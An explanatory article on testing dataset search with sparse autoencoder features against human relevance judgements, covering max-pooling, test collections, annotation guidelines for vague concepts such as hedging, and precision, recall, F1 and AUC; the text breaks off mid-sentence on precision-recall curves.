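# Judging data retrieval by activation features against human relevance annotations

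## How can activation features be used to search a dataset, and what does a test need?

Activation-based retrieval searches a collection of texts using a language model's internal signals instead of keywords. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Researchers can split that list into separate signals, many of which respond to something a person would recognise, such as an apology, a legal citation or a passage in German. To find apologetic texts in a large dataset, a searcher can run the dataset through the model and keep the texts on which the matching signal is strong. Human readers must then judge whether those texts really are apologetic. The methods for organising their judgements come from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines and library catalogues.

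### From tokens to features

The usual source of such signals is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a few active units out of a large dictionary. One unit of the dictionary is a feature, and the number it takes on a token is its activation. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the calculation as

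$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

where **x** is the model's list of numbers for one token. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a direction that belongs to one feature. Multiplying the row by **x** measures how far the token's state points in that direction, $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$ shifts the result up or down, and the function σ typically turns negative values into zero. The output **a** holds one activation per feature, and almost all of them are zero on any given token.

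Training sets the values in the rows. The second half of the network, the decoder, approximates the original numbers as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$, and training reduces the error of this approximation while keeping few features active. The standard method, described in *Latent Terms* (2026), adds to the squared error a penalty on the total size of the activations. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep only the *k* largest activations and set the rest to zero. The dictionary is larger than the list it replaces because, under the "superposition hypothesis" summarised in *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), a network can encode more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once.

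The SAE learns features that help it reconstruct its training data, without being given a list of concepts to find. A searcher's concept may therefore correspond to one feature, a dozen narrower ones, or none.

A trained feature also has no name, so researchers attach a description, a short phrase describing what the feature responds to, usually written by a language model. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE from the company Goodfire, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, with 65,536 features. They reused 61,521 existing descriptions. Where they wanted better ones, they showed a language model ten texts that activate the feature and ten that do not, and asked it what property separates the two groups. A description is thus inferred from about twenty texts, and it can be wrong even when the feature responds consistently.

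### From tokens to texts

An SAE of this kind gives one activation per token, whereas a search has to rank or select whole texts. Jiang and colleagues bridge the gap by max-pooling, which gives a text the highest activation that any of its tokens reaches:

$$\tilde{v}_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} a_i(t)$$

for feature *i*, text *d* and tokens *t*. The same idea is at work in simpler counts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a tool named SAEfarer for browsing features, defines a feature's activation rate as the percentage of texts in which it activates on at least one token. This amounts to max-pooling with a threshold of zero.

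Max-pooling scores a text by its highest token activation, so a long and otherwise neutral letter with a single sarcastic aside can score as high as a letter that is sarcastic throughout. An annotator who reads the whole letter may well decide that it is not sarcastic, and so disagree with the search even though the feature responded correctly to the aside. Longer texts also have more tokens, and so more chances of a high peak. SAEs trained on whole-text representations avoid the problem, but their activations cannot be traced to a particular token. O'Neill and colleagues trained such SAEs on more than 420,000 abstracts of scientific papers, each condensed into one list of numbers.

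The model that reads the texts need not have written them. Most interpretability work uses an SAE to study the model whose activations it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues instead use Llama only as a "reader model" for Reddit stories, biology abstracts and the output of other companies' models.

### The search, step by step

A search starts with a query describing the concept or property that the texts should have. Jiang and colleagues focus mainly on property-based retrieval, which means searching for texts with an implicit attribute such as tone, formatting or reasoning style. Their procedure has three steps.

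First, an embedding model converts the query and each feature description into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The features whose descriptions are closest to the query become the candidates.

In an optional next step, a language model receives the query and the candidate feature descriptions, discards irrelevant features and ranks the rest. The prompt defines a relevant feature as one that is likely to appear in a text that fulfils the query. The model has no access to the texts or the activations, so it cannot detect a false description. Skipping this step saves money but slightly reduced quality in the reported tests.

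Finally, each text receives a score, the weighted sum of its max-pooled activations on the chosen features:

$$s(d) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\tilde{v}_i(d)$$

A temperature setting controls how the weight spreads across features. When the temperature is near zero, the top feature gets almost all the weight, and raising it lets more features contribute. The texts with the highest scores come first.

In one favorable example, the query asked for responses in which a model repeats itself or seems stuck in a loop. The top feature was described as "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop", and the first texts returned included a French passage that kept repeating "de la peur et de la peur" and a recipe that kept listing diced tomato and diced onion. A search that compared embeddings of the query and the texts directly returned a remark about a model's context memory getting corrupted, which discusses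 the fault without exhibiting it. The authors chose this example to illustrate a strength, and the feature's description happened to repeat the query almost word for word.

A simpler method is to pick one feature by hand. The searcher browses features in a tool such as SAEfarer, reads some of the texts that activate a promising one, and sets an activation threshold. The search returns every text above that threshold, as a set instead of a ranking. The feature's description matters much less because the searcher has read real texts. But a single feature may cover only part of the concept, and the searcher may have picked it because it did well on the texts they read. A fair test therefore needs texts that weren't used to choose the feature.

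Some evidence suggests that searching with one feature is often not enough. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.01, which is close to searching with only the top feature, results were poor on all their datasets. They attributed this to feature descriptions that are "fine-grained and imprecise". However, software chose these features by their descriptions, and a person who had inspected the texts that activate each feature might have chosen better.

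### What a test needs

In information retrieval, test collections have been the standard way to test search systems since the 1960s. A test collection consists of a set of documents, a set of topics or queries, and a set of relevance judgements (Sanderson, 2010, *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*). A relevance judgement is a decision, made by a person unless stated otherwise, about whether or how well a text fits a query. A researcher runs every query through a search system and scores the results against the judgements. Another researcher can then test a different system on the same collection and compare the two directly.

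The test collection took its present form in Cyril Cleverdon's work at Cranfield in England. According to Sanderson, Cleverdon's first large collection held 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions, each designed to retrieve one particular paper, and a search succeeded if it returned that paper. This design can detect a miss, but it can't show whether the other papers returned are relevant. For the second collection, Cranfield II, Cleverdon took around 200 recent papers and asked their authors to state the question behind their work and rate their own references by relevance to it on a five-point scale. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against all 221 questions, about 309,000 pairs, and sent possible additions back to the authors.

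In the 1990s, TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, applied the approach to far larger collections of news articles. Voorhees, in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, counts TREC among the modern examples of the Cranfield paradigm. The paradigm's attraction is experimental control. When the texts, queries and judgements stay fixed, a difference in score comes from the search method.

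Three quantities recur throughout the subject:

- Precision is the share of hits that are relevant.
- Recall is the share of relevant texts that are hits.
- Prevalence is the share of all texts in the dataset that are relevant.

Precision and recall depend on where the searcher sets the threshold, while prevalence is a fact about the dataset and the query.

Cranfield-style tests need adjusting before they can be used for feature search. Voorhees notes in the slides for a talk, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, that these tests treat relevance as similarity of topic. That does not work when the query is for a property of the text. The recipe stuck on diced tomato is about food, but it is relevant because of how it goes wrong. Annotators therefore need a description of the property and instructions to disregard the subject matter. Judging also takes a lot of work. Jiang and colleagues built collections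 of 10,000 texts with 30 to 50 queries each, so each collection has at least 300,000 text-query pairs, roughly as many as all of Cranfield II. They used a language model to judge them.

### Where a search can fail

A low score in such a test may come from a problem with the feature, its description, or the match between the query and the description. Each problem needs a different fix, but the score alone is not enough to tell which one occurred.

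A feature fails when its activations do not follow any one concept. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking how well descriptions fit features, shows one that activates strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words. A general feature can also stay at zero on texts that plainly fit it, because a more specific feature takes over some of its cases. Researchers call this feature absorption. And the right feature may not exist. Jiang and colleagues tried a smaller SAE with about 16,000 features and found none whose description mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic", though their test texts included some in Croatian.

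A poor description of a feature is easy to mistake for a poor feature. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years of experience under one's belt, but whose description was simply "belt". If someone relied on such descriptions to find texts in which speakers boast of experience they have gained, the search would not select this feature and would miss many relevant texts. Annotators would find low recall. A search for articles about clothing accessories would select the feature but return texts about people's experience, such as football managers with several seasons under their belts, and annotators would find low precision. In both cases the feature responded reliably to the expression, and a better description would solve the problem.

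A query can be matched to the wrong feature even when the feature's description is accurate. For the query that a model's response should be brief or concise, the top feature in Jiang and colleagues' search was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses". The wording is similar, but the feature describes requests for brevity rather than brief responses. A query for stories with an artificial intelligence among the characters led to a feature for references to artificial intelligence "as a technology or concept". Both queries were among those where the feature search trailed its strongest competitor by the most. The mismatches are a likely cause, but this is unproven because the final score draws on several features and Jiang and colleagues did not check each description separately.

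Comparing a single feature's strongest hits first with the query and then with the feature's description can help locate the fault in a search. If the texts fit the description but not the query, the fault is probably in how the query was matched to the feature. If the texts clearly share something that the description doesn't mention, the description is wrong. If they share nothing that a reader can name, the feature itself is probably at fault. This check works only for irrelevant hits. To find relevant texts that the search missed, annotators must also judge texts on which the feature activates weakly or not at all.

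### Judging a search and judging an explanation

Much of the published work on SAE features measures how well a description explains a feature. Those scores can be mistaken for evidence about search, which needs a different standard of comparison. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues had a language model decide which texts have the property named in a feature's description, then compared those judgments with the feature's activations. A good result means that the description and the feature agree, but it doesn't show whether either matches what a searcher had in mind.

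Puri and colleagues' "belt" example shows how much the two can differ. Their measures rely on a language model's ratings. The description scored badly when the model used it to write new texts, because texts about belts did not activate the feature. It scored well on existing texts, presumably because the idiom contains the word "belt". Someone who looked only at the second result would have accepted the description.

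The two purposes also differ over what makes a good feature. Puri and colleagues' framework allows a feature to respond to several unrelated topics, as long as its description names them all. A searcher who wants only one of those topics will get irrelevant results from the others, however accurate the description is. O'Neill and colleagues tested each description by asking a second language model to predict activation on three abstracts that activated the feature and three that did not. That is a reasonable check on an explanation, but half the sample is positive by design, while in a real dataset the searcher's concept may appear in one text out of a thousand.

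An explanation of a model has to show a causal link that a search does not need. Puri and colleagues test for "faithfulness", whether changing a feature's activation makes the model produce more text that expresses the concept. A search only needs high activations to coincide with relevant texts, because the reader model produces no text. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier finding of a feature that could be used to separate human-written from machine-written text in one dataset, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The feature would be a weak account of how a model recognises machine writing, but it might work well as a filter for that dataset. Anyone applying it to a new dataset would first need fresh relevance judgements.

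## What counts as a relevant hit when the concept is vague?

People often hope to use features to find properties that are hard to define, such as hedging, flattery, or a response having gone wrong in some way. Annotators need a standard for accepting or rejecting a text, and the same search can get a different score under a different standard. The query for repetitive responses, introduced above, illustrates this.

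### Being about a property and having it

The loop query also covers responses that give the same information several times. Jiang and colleagues compared three searches for it. The first compared embeddings directly and returned, in order, the remark about corrupted context memory, a comment that two models give similarly detailed answers, and a sentence about a "recurrent feature" that reaches beyond a fixed window of tokens. All three results concern language models, but none of the quoted passages repeats itself.

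In the second search, a language model wrote example phrases, such as "The sky is blue" repeated several times, and the search looked for texts close to them. It returned "Grass is green", then a short list of words that begins and ends with "apple", then a numbered list in which every item is the letter "a". The feature search's third hit, after the French passage and the recipe, was a list of albums in which "The Best of Ted Legends" appears repeatedly.

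Information scientists call the relation between a text and its subject "aboutness". In a review of thirty years of work on relevance, Saracevic (2007) describes it as the basic idea behind library classification, but as only one kind of relevance. Property-based retrieval needs a different relation, in which the text is itself an instance of the property. The recipe has this relation to looping because it is a loop, whereas a bug report on looping only has loops as its subject.

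A text can also both name a property and have it. Jiang and colleagues also searched for responses that show their reasoning in steps. The top result in both embedding searches announces its "step-by-step reasoning" and then works through a sum about apples in a bucket. One of the feature search's hits makes no such announcement in the quoted passage, but it goes through the possible answers to a riddle about Bobby's siblings and gives a reason for rejecting a wrong one. Annotators should accept both responses, but a rule to reject any text that names the property would exclude the first.

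A text can also relate to a property by requesting, denying or quoting it. For example, a news report may quote a slur to condemn it. Whether that report is relevant to a query for hate speech depends on the verb in the query. Jiang and colleagues' hate speech query covers texts that express hostility towards a group, which would exclude the report. Their query about fictional universes covers any text that "references or discusses" one, so being about one is enough.

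Whether a text counts as a hit depends as much on the judge's instructions as on the query. Jiang and colleagues gave their language-model judges different standards in different experiments. For retrieval, the judge decided whether the query was "applicable" to the text. For an experiment on correlated features, a text counted if it had the property or was merely "related to the feature's concept". For comparisons between datasets, the judge looked for texts that clearly embodied the property and answered no when unsure. The remark about corrupted memory could defensibly be judged either way under the first standard, and would probably pass the second and fail the third.

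On the loop query, the feature search had an average precision of 0.532, compared with 0.129 for the search with example phrases. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts come early in the ranking. The gap is large, but it is based on one judge's reading of "applicable".

### Explicit or implied, anywhere or throughout

Many of the queries in that benchmark contain the word "explicitly". For example, the model must explicitly admit that it lacks information, or explicitly express empathy. Annotators then don't have to guess what a writer meant, so they will probably agree more often. But explicit admissions of ignorance tend to use a few stock phrases, which a keyword search can find. A feature might also detect a response that avoids a question by changing the subject, which contains no such phrase. Counting only explicit cases may therefore understate what a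 feature adds over keywords, though including implied cases requires more interpretation from annotators and makes their scores noisier.

Queries also differ in how much of the text must have the property. For one of the biology queries, an abstract is relevant if it mentions human or clinical trials. For another, the study must be "primarily" based on computational models. Max-pooling suits the first kind of query. For the second kind, it can give an abstract a high score because of a single passage, as with the long letter that has one sarcastic aside. Averaging the same feature's activations over the text might work better there.

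### Token, passage or whole text

Annotators could judge the token with the highest activation, the passage around it, or the whole text. The token alone is rarely enough. In the looping recipe, "tomato" is an ordinary word, and only the earlier lines make it part of a loop. A reader model such as Llama processes text from left to right, so the activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. To judge a hit fairly, annotators therefore need a passage that reaches back far enough to include the words that produced the activation.

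The text after a feature's peak activation can change whether a response counts as relevant. Suppose a response opens with "You're absolutely right" and then explains why the user is wrong. A feature for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, might peak on the opening words. An annotator who saw only those words would mark the response relevant, but one who read to the end would not. Judging only the passage around the peak is better for diagnosing the feature, but judging the whole text is better for scoring the search, because the searcher receives whole texts. If annotators record both judgments, the evaluator can see how many irrelevant hits come from the feature and how many from max-pooling.

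Sometimes even the whole text is not enough to judge relevance. When Jiang and colleagues' judge assessed a model's response, its prompt included the response but not the user's message. The numbered list of a's could therefore be a malfunction or exactly what the user had requested. To identify malfunctions, annotators would need to see both the message and the response.

### Borderline cases

Some concepts have members that people can list. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions of single neurons in GPT-2 XL by treating each description as a set of strings. The description "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001" and so on, and also phrases such as "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so they tested a finite part of it, and they call the choice of members "an important experimental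 detail". Even this simple description was unclear, because "between" might not include the first and last years. They chose to include them, and remarked that explanations "often need their own explanations".

No one can write such a list for hedging or sycophancy. "It will probably rain tomorrow" contains a hedging word but may state exactly what the forecaster knows. Praise for an essay may be sycophantic or deserved, depending on how good the essay is. An annotator who has only the text, and doesn't know what the forecaster knew or how good the essay was, can judge only by tone. Saracevic suggests that people with more expertise can see connections that go beyond matching topics, while people with little expertise judge relevance much as an automaton would. This is a reason to employ annotators who know some medicine for a query about sycophancy in medical advice.

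### Where a standard can come from

The traditional answer is a written definition. Topics at TREC, the retrieval conference, have usually included a "narrative", a short paragraph describing which documents the assessor should accept or reject. With a written definition, a second annotator can repeat the work and a critic can check it. Disputes are also easier to settle, because people can argue about a rule instead of one another's impressions. But the definition's wording may itself be vague, and its author can't foresee every case. The author may also be tempted to write rules that are easy to apply instead of rules that capture the concept. For example, "The same sentence appears three times" is easy to check, but it would exclude a response that keeps restating one idea in new words.

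A second possible standard is the searcher's purpose, which can settle borderline cases that a dictionary definition leaves open. Saracevic describes relevance as a relation between information and a context, such as a task or a problem. The relation is based on some property, such as topic or usefulness, and can be stronger or weaker. For example, someone removing defective responses from a training set wants the looping recipe but not a song with a refrain, while a linguist studying repetition may want both.

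In 1992 the information scientist Stephen Harter took this idea much further. He rejected topical relevance altogether and argued that a text is relevant if it changes the reader's state of mind. He borrowed from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, in which information is more relevant the more it affects a person's thinking and the less effort it takes to process. Saracevic finds both proposals useful but points out that neither had been tested. An influential 1990 review by Schamber, Eisenberg and Nilan held that relevance changes with time and situation, which he considers close to a truism. In an earlier paper, *Relevance reconsidered*, Saracevic (1996) sorted the field's ideas into systems, communication, situational and psychological frameworks, and proposed a fifth based on interaction.

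Purpose is awkward to use directly as a test standard. In Harter's view, the fortieth looping recipe is less relevant than the first because the reader learns little from it, but the feature's activation on that recipe is the same however many the reader has already seen. Judgements tied to one person's state of mind are also hard for others to reuse. A practical compromise is to use the purpose to write the definition and have annotators apply that definition.

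The third option is to give annotators example texts and ask whether a new text is of the same kind. This helps when people recognise a property more easily than they can define it. However, two texts can resemble each other in ways unrelated to that property. In the loop experiment, the search with example phrases started from repetitions of "The sky is blue" and found "Grass is green", which shares the style of the example but not the repetition. Human annotators are unlikely to make that mistake, but they may still focus on an accidental trait, especially if all the examples share it. Each example therefore needs a stated reason why it qualifies, and preferably a near-identical text that doesn't qualify. The examples must not come from the feature's own hits, because annotators would then be judging how much the hits resemble each other.

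### When the standard moves towards the hits

A searcher who reads the hits before settling the definition can raise the score without improving the search. For example, suppose a searcher wants answers that are vaguer than the facts require, and 55 of the feature's 100 strongest hits fit. Another 35 merely contain polite phrases, such as "you might want to check the oven". If the searcher then decides that polite phrases count as hedging, precision on the same 100 texts rises from 55 to 90 per cent.

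Recall may fall at the same time. Suppose the dataset contains 200 answers of the original kind and 2,000 others with polite phrases. The search found 55 of 200 relevant texts (about 28 per cent) under the old definition, but 90 of 2,200 (about 4 per cent) under the new one. An evaluator who judges only the strongest hits will see that precision rose without noticing that recall fell.

A narrower definition can have the same effect. The feature's top three hits for the loop query all repeat words exactly. Someone who had read them might limit the concept to word-for-word repetition, although the original query also covered repeated information. A rival search better at finding paraphrased repetition would then lose credit for those results.

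Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people changing their standards in this way. Nine practitioners who used language models tried a tool for writing automatic checks on model outputs. Most worked on a task in which a model extracted entity names from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad and wrote or edited the criteria for the checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's outputs, which the paper calls "criteria drift".

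Two participants, for instance, at first rejected any output that included anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept outputs whose entities were mostly proper nouns. More of the same outputs would pass under this looser standard.

The study also found that people can share a criterion but interpret it differently. Every participant had a rule against hashtags in the output. One took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" entirely, and another wanted the model to return "Nike" without the symbol. A third participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those grades would look reliable in the data, although the annotator no longer agreed with them.

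Two participants graded five to ten outputs before choosing criteria and found this useful, but people who graded first still refined their criteria later. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve the problem, because the criteria depend on which outputs people happen to see. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the law. The evidence is limited to nine people, in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, who were free to change their criteria. Annotators working from someone else's definition have less freedom to add rules, though they can still reinterpret the existing ones. The study does not estimate how much changes in criteria would shift a retrieval score.

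Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess earlier outputs when the criteria change, grading each criterion separately, and giving an automatic judge examples of good and bad outputs. They compare the first suggestion to how teachers revise a marking scheme as they find common errors and then regrade. The study did not test whether these suggestions work.

The designers of a retrieval test can write and revise the annotation guidelines using texts that the feature did not select. A random sample is a good start, but it may contain no instances of a rare property. The designers can then add hits from a keyword search or another kind of search, or write some instances themselves. Once the guidelines are fixed, annotators receive the feature's hits mixed with other texts, without seeing the activations or the feature's description.

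Some hits will still raise questions that the guidelines don't answer. Annotators can leave these to someone who doesn't know which search returned them. If the definition has to change, annotators should rejudge every text, including those from rival searches. Searchers sometimes learn from the results what they really wanted, and it's fine for them to adopt a better definition, but the feature should then be scored on new texts.

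### Leaving out ambiguous texts

Another way to deal with a vague concept is to remove the unclear cases. Huang and colleagues built two sets of test sentences for each neuron description. For the first, they used the language model GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and place each in a sentence. For the second, they collected words on which the neuron was active, with the surrounding sentences, and used GPT-3.5 to classify whether those words fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones. Some errors arose because a word fit one interpretation of the description but not another. For example, the description "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots" might mean all technology or only those two subjects.

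Removing ambiguous sentences made sense for that study because it tested whether descriptions predict when neurons activate, and such sentences can't confirm or refute a prediction. The study can't have lost many sentences this way. A search for sycophancy would produce many more unclear cases, and the searcher would have to deal with all of them.

Suppose a search returns 100 texts, of which 50 are clearly relevant, 20 are clearly irrelevant and 30 are ambiguous. If the evaluator drops the ambiguous texts, precision is 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent. Counting them all as irrelevant gives 50 per cent, and counting them all as relevant gives 80 per cent. A reader who sees only the first figure can't tell that 30 of the 100 hits were ambiguous. Dropping ambiguous texts can also distort a comparison between searches, since one may return mostly clear cases and another mostly borderline ones. It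 affects recall too, because the count then leaves out ambiguous texts that the search missed.

It is better to keep "unclear" as a verdict, state how many texts received it, and report precision twice, once counting those texts as relevant and once counting them as irrelevant. A graded scale can capture texts that have the property weakly, but those are different from texts whose status nobody can determine.

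### A judging guide for "responses that hedge"

Suppose a team preparing training data wants to find and rewrite answers that are vaguer than they need to be, and its query is "responses that hedge". Answers that express honest doubt don't need rewriting, so the team's working definition is that a response hedges if it weakens or avoids an answer that a well-informed writer could have given plainly.

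The annotators' instructions could then read as follows:

- Read the user's message and the whole response before deciding.
- Ignore whether the response discusses hedging. Decide whether it hedges.
- Count implied hedging, such as a list of considerations with no conclusion when the question has a plain answer.
- Do not count real uncertainty, polite suggestions, or the speech of fictional characters.
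- Give one verdict on whether any passage hedges and another on whether the main answer does.
- If you can't tell whether a plain answer exists, spend two minutes looking it up. If you still can't tell, choose "unclear".
- Copy out the words that decided your verdict. If the problem is a missing answer, note what is missing.

The following invented cases show how to apply the rules.

| User's message | Response | Any passage hedges? | Main answer hedges? | Reason |
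|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain? | "It may do, although views differ." | Yes | Yes | The fact is settled. |
| Which is larger, France or Belgium? | Several facts about both countries, but no answer | Yes | Yes | It avoids a plain answer without using any hedging words. |
| What causes the tides? | A clear explanation, with an aside that the Moon "arguably" orbits the Earth | Yes | No | Only the aside hedges. |
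| Will it rain here next Friday? | "Probably, but forecasts a week ahead are often wrong." | No | No | The doubt is real. |
| How do I stop hedging in my essays? | "Delete 'perhaps' and 'it seems'." | No | No | It is about hedging but does not hedge. |
| Is my bread ready? It sounds hollow when I tap it. | "Yes. You might want to let it cool before slicing." | No | No | The suggestion is merely polite. |
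| Is this clause in my lease enforceable? | "It may not be, depending on local law." | Unclear | Unclear | Only a lawyer could say whether a plainer answer was possible. |

Before finalizing the guide, two people should apply it separately to a few dozen texts and compare their reasons. A keyword search for words like "may" and "perhaps" will find some of these texts but miss responses like the one about France and Belgium. The team can find those by reading responses to factual questions with known answers.

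Max-pooling can turn a text like the response about tides into a hit because of one word. The response counts as relevant in the third column and irrelevant in the fourth, so the team can calculate precision under either standard. The fourth column matters more to this team, because a single "arguably" is hardly worth a rewrite. Researchers studying how models express doubt would also want the rain forecast, so they would need a different definition and new judgements for the same hits.

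## What do precision and recall measure at a given activation threshold?

Once annotators have judged the texts, an evaluator can score a search by counting. Suppose annotators have judged all 10,000 language model responses in a dataset and found that 200 of them hedge, a prevalence of 2 per cent. In practice, an evaluator would estimate the counts from a sample. A searcher has a feature that seems to respond to hedging, and the search returns every response where the feature's max-pooled activation is above a threshold.

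A hit is a true positive (TP) if it is relevant and a false positive (FP) if it is not. A relevant text that the search misses is a false negative (FN), and an irrelevant text that it leaves out is a true negative (TN). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The same feature gives very different results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hits | Relevant hits | Relevant texts missed | Precision | Recall |
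|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 900 | 160 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High | 50 | 45 | 155 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

Raising the threshold can only remove retrieved texts, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because irrelevant texts tend to be more common among weak activations. But precision can fall if the strongest activations come from texts the annotators reject, such as legal disclaimers, because a very high threshold would then return little else.

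Precision at a threshold is an average over all the hits above it, so the weakest hits may be relevant much less often than that average. Of the 150 texts between the high and middle thresholds, 75 are relevant (one in two), compared with only 40 of the 700 texts between the middle threshold and zero (about one in eighteen).

Recall has limits that depend on the threshold and the feature. A search that returns 50 texts can find at most 50 of the 200 relevant ones, so the recall of 0.23 at the high threshold is close to the maximum of 0.25. The feature also has an activation of exactly zero on 40 relevant responses and 9,060 irrelevant ones. No threshold can separate these two groups, so recall can't exceed 0.80 unless the search returns the whole dataset.

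In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for features that stay at zero on texts that seem to fit them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had about a million features and was trained on activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Features in larger SAEs activated on fewer of their new passages on average.

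The new passages might have failed to activate the features because they were poor imitations, so human readers compared 62 of the failures with passages that do activate the feature. They rated 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the originals. Activating passages got the same rating 83 per cent of the time, so the features seem to be responsible for most of the failures. But the new passages imitate the feature's own examples, so the result is close to recall at a threshold of zero for the concept that the feature appears to represent, which may not be the searcher's concept. Tian and colleagues also excluded 79 per cent of the features they sampled, because those features were too rare or did not activate reliably on shortened examples.

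### Combining precision and recall

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.29 at the zero threshold, 0.60 at the middle one and 0.36 at the high one. It stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a precision of 0.90 does little to make up for a recall of 0.23.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the relevant hits by all texts that are relevant, returned or both:

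$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The three thresholds give 0.17, 0.43 and 0.22. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so IoU is usually lower but always ranks searches in the same order, and reporting both adds no information.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which few searchers would choose. A search with precision 0.90 and recall 0.45 has an F1 of 0.60, the same as the middle threshold, but it would suit someone who wants few irrelevant examples much better. Precision and recall can therefore change a lot while F1 barely changes. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which argues that the most reliable signals of a concept lie among the highest activations, used SAE features to detect known concepts in texts and images. F1 for SAE features was similar whichever fraction of the highest activations the detector relied on, but precision and recall may still have moved in opposite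 directions.

Accuracy, the share of all responses that the search classifies correctly, is almost useless here. It is 98.4 per cent at both the middle and the high threshold, but a search that returns nothing scores 98.0 per cent, because 9,800 of the 10,000 responses don't hedge.

### Why precision falls when the concept is rarer

Suppose the searcher moves to a dataset where only 20 of 10,000 responses hedge. The feature still activates above the middle threshold on 60 per cent of hedging responses and 0.8 per cent of the others. The search then returns 12 relevant texts and about 81 irrelevant ones, so precision drops from 0.60 to 0.13 even though the feature is exactly as good as before. If π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false positive rate (the share of irrelevant texts that the search returns), then

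$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here is precision for the same feature at four levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Zero threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Recall is the same in every row. The calculation assumes that r and f stay fixed, but changing the dataset in practice often changes them too. For instance, medical advice may contain more honest doubt than cooking advice, and a hedging feature is likely to return such text by mistake.

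The first row matters because many tests of features use artificial datasets in which the concept is common. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, for detecting concepts and steering models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contain it, and the training set paired them with 72 texts that answer unrelated instructions. The test sets have the same structure, plus harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense. For example, a test for river banks might include a text about a bank that lends money.

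Those harder negatives make the benchmark more demanding, and balanced sets let researchers compare methods with little effort. But precision computed on balanced sets would be close to the figures near the top of the table. If the searcher's concept appears in one text in 500, the bottom row gives a better estimate of precision.

Constructed sets can also make precision look too low. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that often only the texts generated for a concept are labeled as having it. Some of the other texts may have the concept too, and correctly retrieving one of those counts as a false positive.

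### Scores that cover every threshold

Evaluators who don't want to pick a threshold often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of SAE features as inputs to classifiers, describes AUC as a single measure across all thresholds, with 1 for perfect classification and 0.5 for chance. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen relevant text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half.

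Joining the points for the running example's three thresholds with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.88, which is high for a search whose best F1 is 0.60. About 0.83 of the 0.88 comes from the part of the curve beyond the zero threshold, which no searcher would use because the search would start to return texts that don't activate the feature at all.

AUC also doesn't change with prevalence, because recall and the false positive rate don't. The feature's AUC is 0.88 in every row of the table above, whether its precision at the middle threshold is 0.99 or 0.13. This makes AUC useful for comparing detectors on datasets with different mixtures of texts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes an alternative to SAEs that divides a model's activations into regions. It reports a mean AUC of 0.937 on AxBench, 0.026 above the strongest dictionary-based baseline,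 which used an SAE. The comparison between the methods is fair, but a searcher can't work out from either figure how many irrelevant texts to expect among the hits.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is more informative for rare concepts. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step and weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

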